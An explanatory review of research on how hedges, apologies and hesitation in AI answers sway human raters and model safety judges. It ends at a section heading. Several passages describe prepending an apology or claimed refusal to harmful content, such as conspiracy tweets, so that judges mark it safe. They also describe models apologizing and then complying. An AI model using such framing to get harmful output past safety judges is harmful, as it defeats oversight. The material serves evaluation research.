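# Whether Hedging, Apology and Visible Hesitation in AI Outputs Distort Human Safety Judgments

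## What raters see and what counts as a distortion

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge what the models write. These raters decide whether an answer is harmful, whether it is correct, or which of two answers is better. AI answers often contain phrases like "I'm not sure, but", "I'm sorry" and "wait, let me reconsider", and such a phrase might change an answer's rating even when the substance is the same. Developers use ratings to compare and train models, so the change can affect both.

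Researchers have tested how wording affects paid raters, ordinary users and language models that stand in for raters. Few have tested its effect on people judging safety, so for each result it matters who judged and what they judged.

### The rater's task

A rater sees a prompt (what a user typed) and one or two outputs, follows a guideline on what to look for, and returns a label. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for 2,000 prompts on illicit behavior. Reviewers saw each prompt with two outputs, in random order and without the models' names. They scored each output from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) for the risk of enabling harm, then picked the more helpful one and the one that better balanced helpfulness against harm. Three to five people judged each pair. OpenAI didn't show them its content policy because it wanted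 their own sense of what is safe.

Other guidelines are much more specific. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) used labels from annotators who had trained on a detailed rubric with worked examples, with three annotators per pair. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, parents considered whether an answer would materially help someone who wanted to harm a child. The survey in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covered 160 spoken dialogues, and raters chose a category of harm, a severity and an action for the system to take. They read the transcript and heard the audio, so they could hear a pause or an "um". Tone can presumably influence labels more when the guidelines are less specific.

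A *safety judgment* is a decision on whether an output is harmful, or on which of two outputs is safer. Many rating tasks have little to do with harm. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had crowdworkers mark whether outputs contained each of ten kinds of error, including harmful content, factual mistakes and needless refusals, while a separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Correctness differs from safety, since working instructions for a weapon are correct but harmful. Wording that affects one kind of judgment therefore may not affect the other.

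Developers can then use the label in evaluation, in release decisions, in training, or in more than one of these. For evaluation, OpenAI used its reviewers' labels to check its automated graders and to compare two of its models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. For training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fitting a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer and then training the language model to produce outputs that score well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data remain central to safety training, even as developers turn to other signals for reasoning. Increasingly, a language model, called a *model judge*, produces the label instead of a person.

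### One answer in four wordings

Suppose a user asks how to clear a drain, and the model recommends a mixture of bleach and vinegar. The advice is dangerous, since the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Here it is in four (invented) versions:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | You can clear the drain with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but perhaps you can clear the drain with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. |
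| Apologetic | I'm sorry about my last answer. You can clear the drain with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. |
| Hesitant | You can clear the drain with... wait, let me reconsider. You can clear the drain with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. |

A *hedge*, which some papers call a weakener, is wording that weakens a claim. Its opposite, a *strengthener*, marks certainty, as in "I'm certain" or "definitely". An answer with neither is a *plain statement*. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners from the output of nine language models. An *apology* expresses regret, either before a refusal or after an error. *Visible hesitation* means signs of doubt as the model produces an answer: pauses, fillers, "wait", or self-correction in displayed reasoning. A *cue* is any of these, considered apart from the content it comes with.

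The plain version, with no hedge or strengthener, is the natural baseline for an experiment, but readers seem to take it as confident rather than neutral. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 users the openings of an AI's answers to trivia questions. The users chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with a strengthener. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

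### Trust, reliance, detection and preference

Studies of these cues measure at least four things, which can move separately.

*Stated trust* is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people. *Reliance* is the behavior of acting on the output. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) distinguishes the two in a study of 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, sorting the replies by whether the user accepted, checked or challenged the answer. Such logs don't record users' private beliefs. *Error detection* means noticing that something is wrong. *Preference* is a choice between outputs, or a score for overall quality, and is the measure used most directly in RLHF.

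Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured several of these at once. Each of 800 online workers read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. The researchers planted flaws in some explanations and varied the wording between hedged, neutral and confident. Participants reported an error in 50% of cases with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed (trust averaged 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 on a seven-point scale), so measuring trust alone would have missed the effect of wording on error reports.

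Preference ratings can also be a poor measure of error detection. In the ratings that Hosking and colleagues gathered, overall quality scores dropped most when an answer refused a reasonable request, and far less when it contained a factual error. A rater's preference for an answer therefore doesn't establish that the rater judged it to be accurate. How much weight those raters would have given to harm is unknown, because under 1% of the outputs had a harmful-content label.

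### What counts as a distortion

A cue *distorts* a judgment when the judgment changes with the cue while the content stays the same.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran about the cleanest test of whether an apology distorts safety judgments. They added a stock apology to the start of an answer and asked judges whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The right verdict is a tie, because both versions contain the same full answer. Nine of the eleven judges leaned towards the apologetic version. However, all eleven were language models, and the study's human annotators did not take this test.

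Holding content constant is harder when a model rewrites its whole answer. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", which changed the content as well as the wording. The share of answers that raters marked as refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be false. To account for this, the researchers annotated a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate, then compared the crowdworkers' annotations with theirs. By the researchers' labels, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than the ordinary ones, but crowdworkers reported more. This is decent evidence of a distortion in judgments of factuality, though it depends on how accurate the researchers' labels were. Hosking and colleagues left harmfulness out of this experiment because it was so rare.

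Ratings also vary for no good reason. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of user prompts (not model outputs) that made the same request in different words, and that the same person had rated for harm from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it. A single changed rating is therefore little evidence of distortion. A distortion has to appear on average over many raters and answers, and it has to be larger than the variation when the same person rates the same thing twice.

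The phrase "the content stays the same" is hard to apply to hedges, because a hedge changes how strongly the answer asserts its claim, and that can change the risk. If people look up most hedged answers before acting, then "I'm not sure, but perhaps" in front of the bleach advice may prevent an injury, and a rater who scores the hedged version as less harmful could be right about the consequences. The same phrase in front of accurate instructions for a weapon protects nobody, since a person who wants the weapon will try them anyway. Whether a lower harm score counts as a distortion therefore depends partly on whether, under the guideline, raters should judge what the output contains or what is likely to follow from it.

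A cue can also be reliable evidence. If a model hedges mostly when it is wrong, a reader who becomes warier at every hedge is reasoning well. This match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right is called *calibration*. Zhou and colleagues tested its value in a game about obscure capital cities. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking it up. When strengtheners came only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time, on questions few of them could have answered alone.

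The same reaction to hedging can therefore be a distortion in one setting and sensible in another. If an experimenter adds hedges at random, hedging no longer predicts error, and the experimenter will record raters' reaction to it as bias. That reaction may still serve people well when a model hedges more on answers that are more likely to be wrong. Whether a given model does this has to be tested.

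### Sensitivity and threshold

A rater who flags more answers after reading hedges may have become better at spotting bad ones, or may just have become quicker to flag anything. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of bad outputs that the rater flags, and F the share of good outputs that the rater flags. Then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

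Threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A rater with a d′ of zero flags good outputs as often as bad ones, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. A rater with a high c needs a lot of convincing before flagging, while one with a negative c flags readily. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, analysts move those rates slightly towards 50%. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe, replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials.

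A hypothetical rater flags 40% of the bad answers and 15% of the good ones when every answer is plain. Since z(40%) = −0.253 and z(15%) = −1.036, d′ is about 0.78 and c is about 0.65. When every answer carries a hedge, the same rater flags 60% of the bad answers and 30% of the good ones. d′ is still about 0.78, but c drops to about 0.14, which means the rater flags far more answers but is no better at telling bad answers from good ones.

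Accuracy is a poor measure of this change because whether it rises or falls depends on how many answers are bad. It rises from 62.5% to 65% if half are bad, but falls from 80.5% to 69% if one in ten is. The lower threshold isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Among 1,000 answers of which 100 are bad, the rater catches 20 more bad ones and wrongly flags 135 more good ones. That is worthwhile if missing a bad answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

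Real batches mix hedged and plain answers, and then it matters a great deal where the hedges fall. Suppose the same rater reacts to each answer just as before:

| Answers that carry a hedge | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15% | 0.78 |
| All | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| Only the bad ones | 60% | 15% | 1.29 |
| Only the good ones | 40% | 30% | 0.27 |

The rater is the same in each of these rows. Well-placed hedges raise discrimination by more than half, and badly placed ones remove most of it. A side-by-side comparison has no flagging threshold, but a hedge on only one of the two answers has a similar effect, as if points were added to that answer or taken off it.

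Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift of this kind in model judges. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's criteria. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how carefully another AI had checked its work, and whether each customer review supplied as evidence named the restaurant it described. The accounts were worded confidently, so they are a different cue from a hedge. When the reviews did not name the restaurants, wrongful rejections of good recommendations rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The estimate of d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, but it is safer to treat d′ as unchanged, because the judges caught about 99% or more of the errors throughout, and so close to the ceiling d′ depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates.

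Much of the human evidence does not allow the same separation of sensitivity from threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance tend to report accuracy and agreement with the AI, and that both measures can miss a moved threshold. For example, Park and colleagues seem to pool flawed and sound explanations in their overall rates of reported errors for each tone, so confident wording may have made people worse at finding flaws, or only less willing to report any. Telling which would require the rate of false alarms on sound explanations for each tone. Even if people did become worse at finding flaws, it would still be unclear how much was due to the wording and how much to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

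There are three competing views of these cues. The first is that raters mark hedged answers down, even when the answers are right and the hedges are warranted. The second is that raters mistake apology and caution for safety, so they give a harmful answer a better label than it deserves. The third is that hedges mostly help people judge an answer by showing which parts need checking.

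## The view that hedged answers are marked down

A rater with a few minutes to score an answer on an unfamiliar subject can rarely check every claim, but can quickly tell how confident the answer sounds. According to the first view, raters treat that confidence as a sign of quality, so a model scores lower when it states its uncertainty than when it gives an unfounded answer confidently.

### Confident advisers and hesitant witnesses

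Psychologists found a similar tendency in how people judge each other. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers, each of whom estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other made more extreme estimates and was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

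Price and Stone explain this by a *confidence heuristic*, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence affected how many correct forecasts the students thought the adviser had made. This is worrying for AI ratings because it suggests that a confident tone can change what people believe about accuracy, as well as whom they like.

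*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Price and Stone's third experiment hinted at the reverse, since students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. Reflective thinking and need for cognition aren't the same trait, but the conflict makes it hard to say whether more thoughtful raters would judge hedged answers more fairly. Advisers who made several predictions could also look more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more from one prediction to the next. A model that hedges only some of its answers resembles those advisers more than a model that hedges everything does.

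The other source of this view is research on courtroom testimony. In the summer of 1974, researchers taped more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) describes a style of testimony full of hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("uh", "um"), polite forms and statements that rise at the end like questions, and calls it "powerless" because poor and uneducated witnesses used it most.

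To test its effect, they took one witness's testimony from a real trial and had actors record it in a powerless and a "powerful" version with the same facts. The witness had been riding in an ambulance with a sick friend when it collided with a car. The friend died soon afterwards, and the family was suing. Each of 96 undergraduates heard one recording. When a woman played the witness, the powerless version had 22 hedges and 73 hesitations, and the powerful one had 2 and 13. The students then rated the witness from −5 to +5:

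| Rating of the witness | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

Participants rated the witness lower on every question when the testimony was in the powerless style. Conley and colleagues thought a judge's instructions to the jury were unlikely to solve the problem, which suggests that telling raters to ignore tone may not fix AI ratings either. Another 1978 experiment, by Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr, also found that speakers who used the powerful style seemed more credible and attractive.

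The word "powerful" is misleading, though, because the powerful witness didn't sound emphatic. The powerless recordings also contained more than 30 intensifiers such as "very" and "definitely", which would count as strengtheners in an AI output, while the powerful ones contained none. Asked how long she had waited for the ambulance, the powerful witness answered "Twenty minutes", while the powerless witness began "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes". The experiment compared plain testimony with testimony full of doubt and padding, so it is much better evidence that listeners penalize doubt than that they reward assertiveness.

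Later experiments tested hedges and hesitations separately. *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifiers* (Hosman, 1989) found that each affected how authoritative and how sociable a speaker seemed. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (Hosman and Wright, 1987) found that speakers in a simulated trial who used few of either got the best ratings for authority, and that the wording also affected perceptions of guilt. Johnson and colleagues (1989) found that any amount of "uh" and "um" lowered students' ratings of an instructor, and that more was generally worse.

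A poor impression of the speaker doesn't always carry over to the claim. Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002), in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, had 115 students read a speech in favor of higher campus parking fees. Adding 15 or 16 hedges, hesitations and tag questions (such as "isn't it?") had only a small direct effect on students' attitudes to the fees. They review four earlier studies of persuasion, three of which found that style had some effect on attitudes and one of which found none. In one of the three, style mattered more when people heard the message than when they read it. Most people who rate chatbot answers read them, so the courtroom results, which come from audio, may overstate the penalty for a written hedge.

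Even in this carefully built experiment, the hedges changed the argument. In one version of the speech, a professor reports a link between fees and the condition of parking facilities in "virtually every case", while in the powerless version he reports it only in "some cases". Students had good reason to find the powerless version less persuasive, because it made a weaker claim. Research on AI answers has the same problem.

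### Crowdworkers and assertive answers

In the main experiment on how people rate AI answers, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers and had crowdworkers judge them. Five language models from 2023 or earlier wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers instructed the models to sound cautious, to "respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, or to use complex language. Raters saw the answers but not these instructions.

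Crowdworkers judged 1,500 outputs and supplied 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group scored quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Different people gave the two ratings, so the correlation can't come from individuals scoring an answer similarly on everything. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the assertiveness question was labelled "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and people will naturally find a good answer more persuasive than a bad one. Hosking and colleagues also say they can't tell which way the causation runs. One of their models, Command 52B, sounded less assertive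 than the others at a given level of quality, so an answer doesn't need to sound assertive to score well.

The error rates are more informative because there is a reference to check them against. The table leaves out answers that crowdworkers marked as refusals. An inconsistency is a place where the answer misrepresents the request, for example by changing a fact from the article it summarizes.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
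|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. The researchers found the opposite order for both kinds of error, so someone who used the crowdworkers' labels to pick the most accurate style would have picked the assertive one, which had the most errors.

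However, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did in every type of answer. They reported 57% as many in cautious answers, 21% as many in ordinary answers and 9% as many in assertive ones. Cautious answers were therefore at a disadvantage because raters were more lenient with the others, not because they exaggerated the errors in cautious ones. This still matters for training, since a reward model learns from comparisons between answers, but making raters kinder to hedges would leave them missing most of the errors in assertive answers.

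Working conditions probably explain some of the leniency. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. Their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they spent a little under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

An attention check from the same paper suggests how tone could affect an error label. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither of those faults depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion first and let it influence each judgment. A hedge that lowers this overall opinion could lead to extra error reports in the same way.

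One weakness of the study is its small number of expert labels. The reported percentages correspond to about 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The gap between cautious and ordinary answers could easily be chance, so we can't safely conclude that the cautious answers were more accurate. The finding that crowdworkers missed many errors in the assertive answers is much clearer. The people who made the expert labels had also designed the study and expected tone to matter, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

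The other weakness is that the cautious instruction could greatly change an answer's content. Asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin. A user who wanted sloe gin would be right to give that answer a lower score, whatever its tone. Assertive answers scored only slightly above ordinary ones for quality. Cautious answers scored lowest, but it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the hedges and how much from unhelpful content.

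Excluding refusals adds to the problem. It removes about a quarter of the cautious answers, and the models may have refused the harder requests, which would make the remaining cautious answers look more accurate. Hosking and colleagues report that their conclusions barely change when they include the refusals. The comparison of error rates is more reliable than the quality scores because the researchers' labels account for the changed content, but the comparison has no bearing on safety judgments.

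### What raters chose in existing datasets

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same bias in choices that developers had already collected. They studied four public datasets used to train an open-source reward model: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, and one called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise". Each record pairs a text the judge chose with one the judge rejected. They searched all the texts for hedges and strengtheners.

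Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In a thousand pairs, about 50 rejected texts and 45 chosen texts would contain a hedge, so a hedged text was chosen about 47% of the time. If hedging made no difference, that figure would be 50%. The gap is statistically significant, but much too small to support a rule that hedged answers lose.

Strengtheners didn't help either, appearing in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, judges chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. This matches the courtroom research, where the witness who simply answered the question did best. Zhou and colleagues had expected a preference for strengtheners, but they concluded that annotators are biased against uncertainty without being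 biased towards certainty.

"Bias" is too strong a word for this evidence, because the hedged texts may have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. If the preference datasets have a similar gap, a rater who checked only the facts would still reject hedged texts more often. A fair test would show raters the same text with and without its hedges, which these datasets don't allow.

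The counts are also rough. The researchers used software that matches set phrases. They developed it on models' answers to exam-style questions, but the datasets contain other kinds of writing, such as summaries, where a hedge may belong to the text being summarized. The labels in the synthetic dataset may not come from people. Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dataset is the most likely to contain safety judgments, but the published percentages pool all four datasets, so they include no separate figure for choices about harm.

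A small gap in the data can still matter for training. The reward model trained on these datasets scored hedged openings far below plain ones.

### Evidence from newer models

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, provide a more recent check. They analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. These voters are ordinary users who judge by their own standards, unlike paid raters with a guideline. For each pair, an AI model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) decided which answer showed more of a given trait, such as confidence, and the researchers tested how well those labels matched the votes. Their measure runs from −1 to 1:

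strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer has more of a trait than the other. The other term, κ (Cohen's kappa), measures agreement beyond chance and here equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of those pairs in which the voter preferred the answer with more of the trait.

| The preferred answer tended to... | Strength |
|---|---|
| have more structured formatting | 0.17 |
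| be longer | 0.16 |
| be more factually correct | 0.11 |
| make more confident statements | 0.10 |
| acknowledge limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| have a more avoidant tone | −0.07 |

Confidence correlated with winning votes about as strongly as factual correctness did, though an AI judged how confident and correct the answers were. Admitting uncertainty correlated with losing, but more weakly. Formatting and length mattered more than either.

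The −0.05 score for uncertainty is hard to interpret because it could reflect a slight penalty in every pair of answers or a heavy one in a few pairs. If one answer always admitted more uncertainty than the other, the score would mean that the less certain answer won 47.5% of the votes. If the answers differed on this trait in only one pair in five, it would mean that the less certain answer won 37.5% of the votes in those pairs.

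The 0.10 for confident statements and Zhou and colleagues' finding of no advantage for strengtheners can both be true. Zhou and colleagues counted particular phrases, while Findeis and colleagues asked which of two answers was more confident. A plain answer contains no strengthener but would still count as more confident than a hedged one. Both results would follow if people prefer plain answers to hedged ones but don't like an answer more for containing words like "definitely".

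Findeis and colleagues say that their figures are correlations. Voters may have preferred confident answers because those answers were better in other ways, and the same objection applies to the older datasets. Experiments can avoid this problem by adding hedges regardless of whether the answer is right. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people played a word game with advice from a GPT model. Players were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that contained either hedges or "boosters", another name for strengtheners. The hedges were unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so the lower satisfaction can't have come from worse advice.

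Hedging can also make people much less likely to accept correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), users' acceptance of a model's correct contributions fell from 87% to 49% when the model wrongly hedged them, although there were only 13 such cases. These users were deciding whether to go along with an AI partner, which is a different task from rating. A user who turns down a hedged answer may just want to check it first, whereas a rater who gives it a low score trains the model to stop hedging.

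## The view that apology and caution pass for safety

The second view is that raters make the opposite mistake, judging a harmful answer safe because it sounds apologetic or careful. Both views could be right, since a rater might find an anxious, apologetic answer less useful than a plain one but still think it safer. The second mistake can be more serious because it can get someone hurt, while marking down a warranted hedge loses a good answer.

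### How an apology could stand in for safety

Chatbots often open a refusal with an apology, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Apologies therefore tend to appear in the safe outputs of a labelled set, and a judge who learns from that set could learn to look for the apology instead of the harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset where 80% of the safe outputs contain an apology. If a judge's verdicts match the human labels on that dataset, nobody can tell whether the judge recognizes harm or only the word "sorry".

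Suppose that half of all the outputs in this dataset are harmful, and that 5% of the harmful ones contain an apology. A judge who flags only the outputs without an apology will catch 95% of the harmful outputs and be right about 87.5% of all outputs. But if someone adds an apology to every harmful output, this judge will catch none of them.

The shortcut of treating an apology as a sign of safety usually works, since an apology in ordinary outputs is evidence of a refusal. It fails when the apology accompanies harmful content, either because a model apologizes and then complies, or because someone added the apology to get the content past a judge.

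The link between apology and refusal also seems to be weakening. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified their refusals. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologized less in their refusals than older ones. Across all 16, refusals were mostly blunt and moralizing, and models softened them mainly by offering or providing a safer alternative. A judge that still relies on apologies could therefore underrate newer models, which may refuse just as firmly without apologizing.

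### Eleven model judges and one added sentence

The main evidence for this view is Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The researchers collected answers from several models and grouped them into 2,303 pairs. Trained annotators then decided which answer in each pair was safer. Two specialists labelled each pair in the half of the dataset about child abuse, and they agreed 97% of the time. Three people labelled each of the other pairs.

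The judges were eleven language models from five families, all from 2023 or 2024. Each judge received a prompt with two answers and had to pick the safer one or declare a tie. The added apology read "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this". In one example, the apology came before ten tweets promoting the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, and the tweets themselves were unchanged.

The first test is the one described earlier, in which the judge compares an answer with its own apologetic copy. The score is a net win rate:

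net win rate = % of comparisons the apologetic copy won − % the original won

A score of 100 means the apologetic copy always won, and −100 means it always lost. A judge gets 0 by calling every pair a tie or by favoring each copy equally often.

The second test was closer to real use. The judge compared answers from two different models, first unchanged and then with an apology added to every answer from one model. The researchers then repeated this with the apologies on the other model's answers. The score is the average rise, in percentage points, in the apologizing model's win rate. In both tests, the researchers showed each pair in both orders, so that a judge's preference for the first or second position wouldn't affect the results.

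| Judge | Same answer, with and without apology | Two models' answers, apology on one | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68% |
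| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

The scores in the first test are startling (the highest is 98, according to the paper's text), but the two versions differ only in the apology, so even a very slight preference for apologies could decide nearly every comparison. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 97 shows how consistently it favored the apology, but is little evidence of how strongly it did.

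The second test is a better measure of how much an apology sways the judges, because the answers also differed in real ways. The effects are much smaller there but still large enough to matter. When the researchers reran the judges on the same pairs, win rates moved by less than one point, so a shift of 10 or 15 points isn't noise. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the gap between two models is sometimes smaller than this. But they added an apology to every answer from one model and to none from the other. Two real models would rarely differ that much in how often they apologize, so the distortion in an ordinary comparison is probably smaller.

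Checking a judge against human labels wouldn't have revealed the problem. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often and still strongly favored apologies, while Command R Plus, which hardly reacted to them, shared the lowest agreement. (Agreement is an imperfect measure of safety judgment here, because the annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written answer when two were equally safe.)

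Unlike the other judges, Command R preferred answers without the apology. This is understandable, because an answer that claims to refuse and then complies contradicts itself. Since the apology doesn't sway every judge in the same direction, a developer can't correct for apology bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's score.

### Regret or a claimed refusal?

If judges reward any cue that tends to accompany safe answers, other cues should work too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a fake source, since safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, and a closing offer to help with something else, which often follows a refusal. The fake source had no effect on most judges or made them less favorable, with first-test scores from 2 down to −48. The closing offer scored between −17 and 10 in the first test and made almost no difference in the second.

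So correlation with safe answers can't be the whole explanation. The apology may stand out because its second half is a claim that the chatbot "cannot respond". A judge that believed this claim and gave credit for a refusal would produce the same scores as one swayed by the word "sorry". The experiment didn't test the regret or the claimed refusal alone, so it can't separate their effects.

A newer experiment by Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), *Style Over Substance*, provides a little more evidence. They added fixed pieces of text to 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals without changing the originals, and eight automatic judges then labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The table covers four of the judges and five of the additions. It shows how often a judge changed its verdict to safe on a harmful answer it had correctly called unsafe. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were built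 for moderation.

| Text added to a harmful answer | GPT-4o mini | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and refusal, then a "hypothetical" answer | 19.9% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Claim that the material is for a university course | 1.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Opening reflection on the ethics of the request | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Opening disclaimer | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
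| Closing warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers also measured how often each judge gave a different verdict on an unchanged answer. GPT-4o mini did so 0.5% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 1.0% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 1.5%, so the last two showed no sign of being fooled. For Llama Guard 4, they could measure this only on altered answers, where the rate was 0.3%. GPT-4o mini, which also appeared in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, was fooled by the apology and refusal in about one case in five. Taking a majority of three verdicts lowered that only to 18.2%, but a stricter grading instruction that told it to ignore tone lowered it to 1.7%.

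Careful wording had much less effect when it made no new claim. The disclaimer and the ethical reflection got a few harmful answers past the two vulnerable judges, but the evidence for those effects is weaker. Some careful wording instead led judges to flag more harmful answers. With the closing warning added, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful answers that it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught. The disclaimer similarly led Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag ten more. Perhaps stating that the material is dangerous makes the danger easier to detect.

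That closing warning also stated that the model had shared the information "only reluctantly". This is about the closest either experiment comes to testing regret without a claimed refusal, and it fooled none of the judges. The result suggests that the claim to have refused matters more than the contrite tone, but it isn't conclusive, because the warning came after the harmful content rather than before it, and the successful apology also introduced a hypothetical framing that may have contributed to its effect.

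The difference between the 97 from the older experiment and the 0.4% from the newer one does not show that judges have become less susceptible. Choosing between two near-identical answers is a different task from labelling one answer, and a cue that decides a close comparison may be far too weak to change a verdict on flagrantly harmful text. The 2026 experiment also used small and mid-sized judges and left out the most capable models.

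The mistake can also happen when an experimenter adds nothing to the answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu prompt that asked for tactics to run an advertising campaign with an unauthorized deepfake of a brand's spokesperson. One model gave a step-by-step procedure followed by a short section on ethics. The model judge found the answer acceptable and cited the ethics discussion as a reason. This is a single case with no apology involved, but it is exactly the error that the second view predicts.

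### Caution and perceived harm in people

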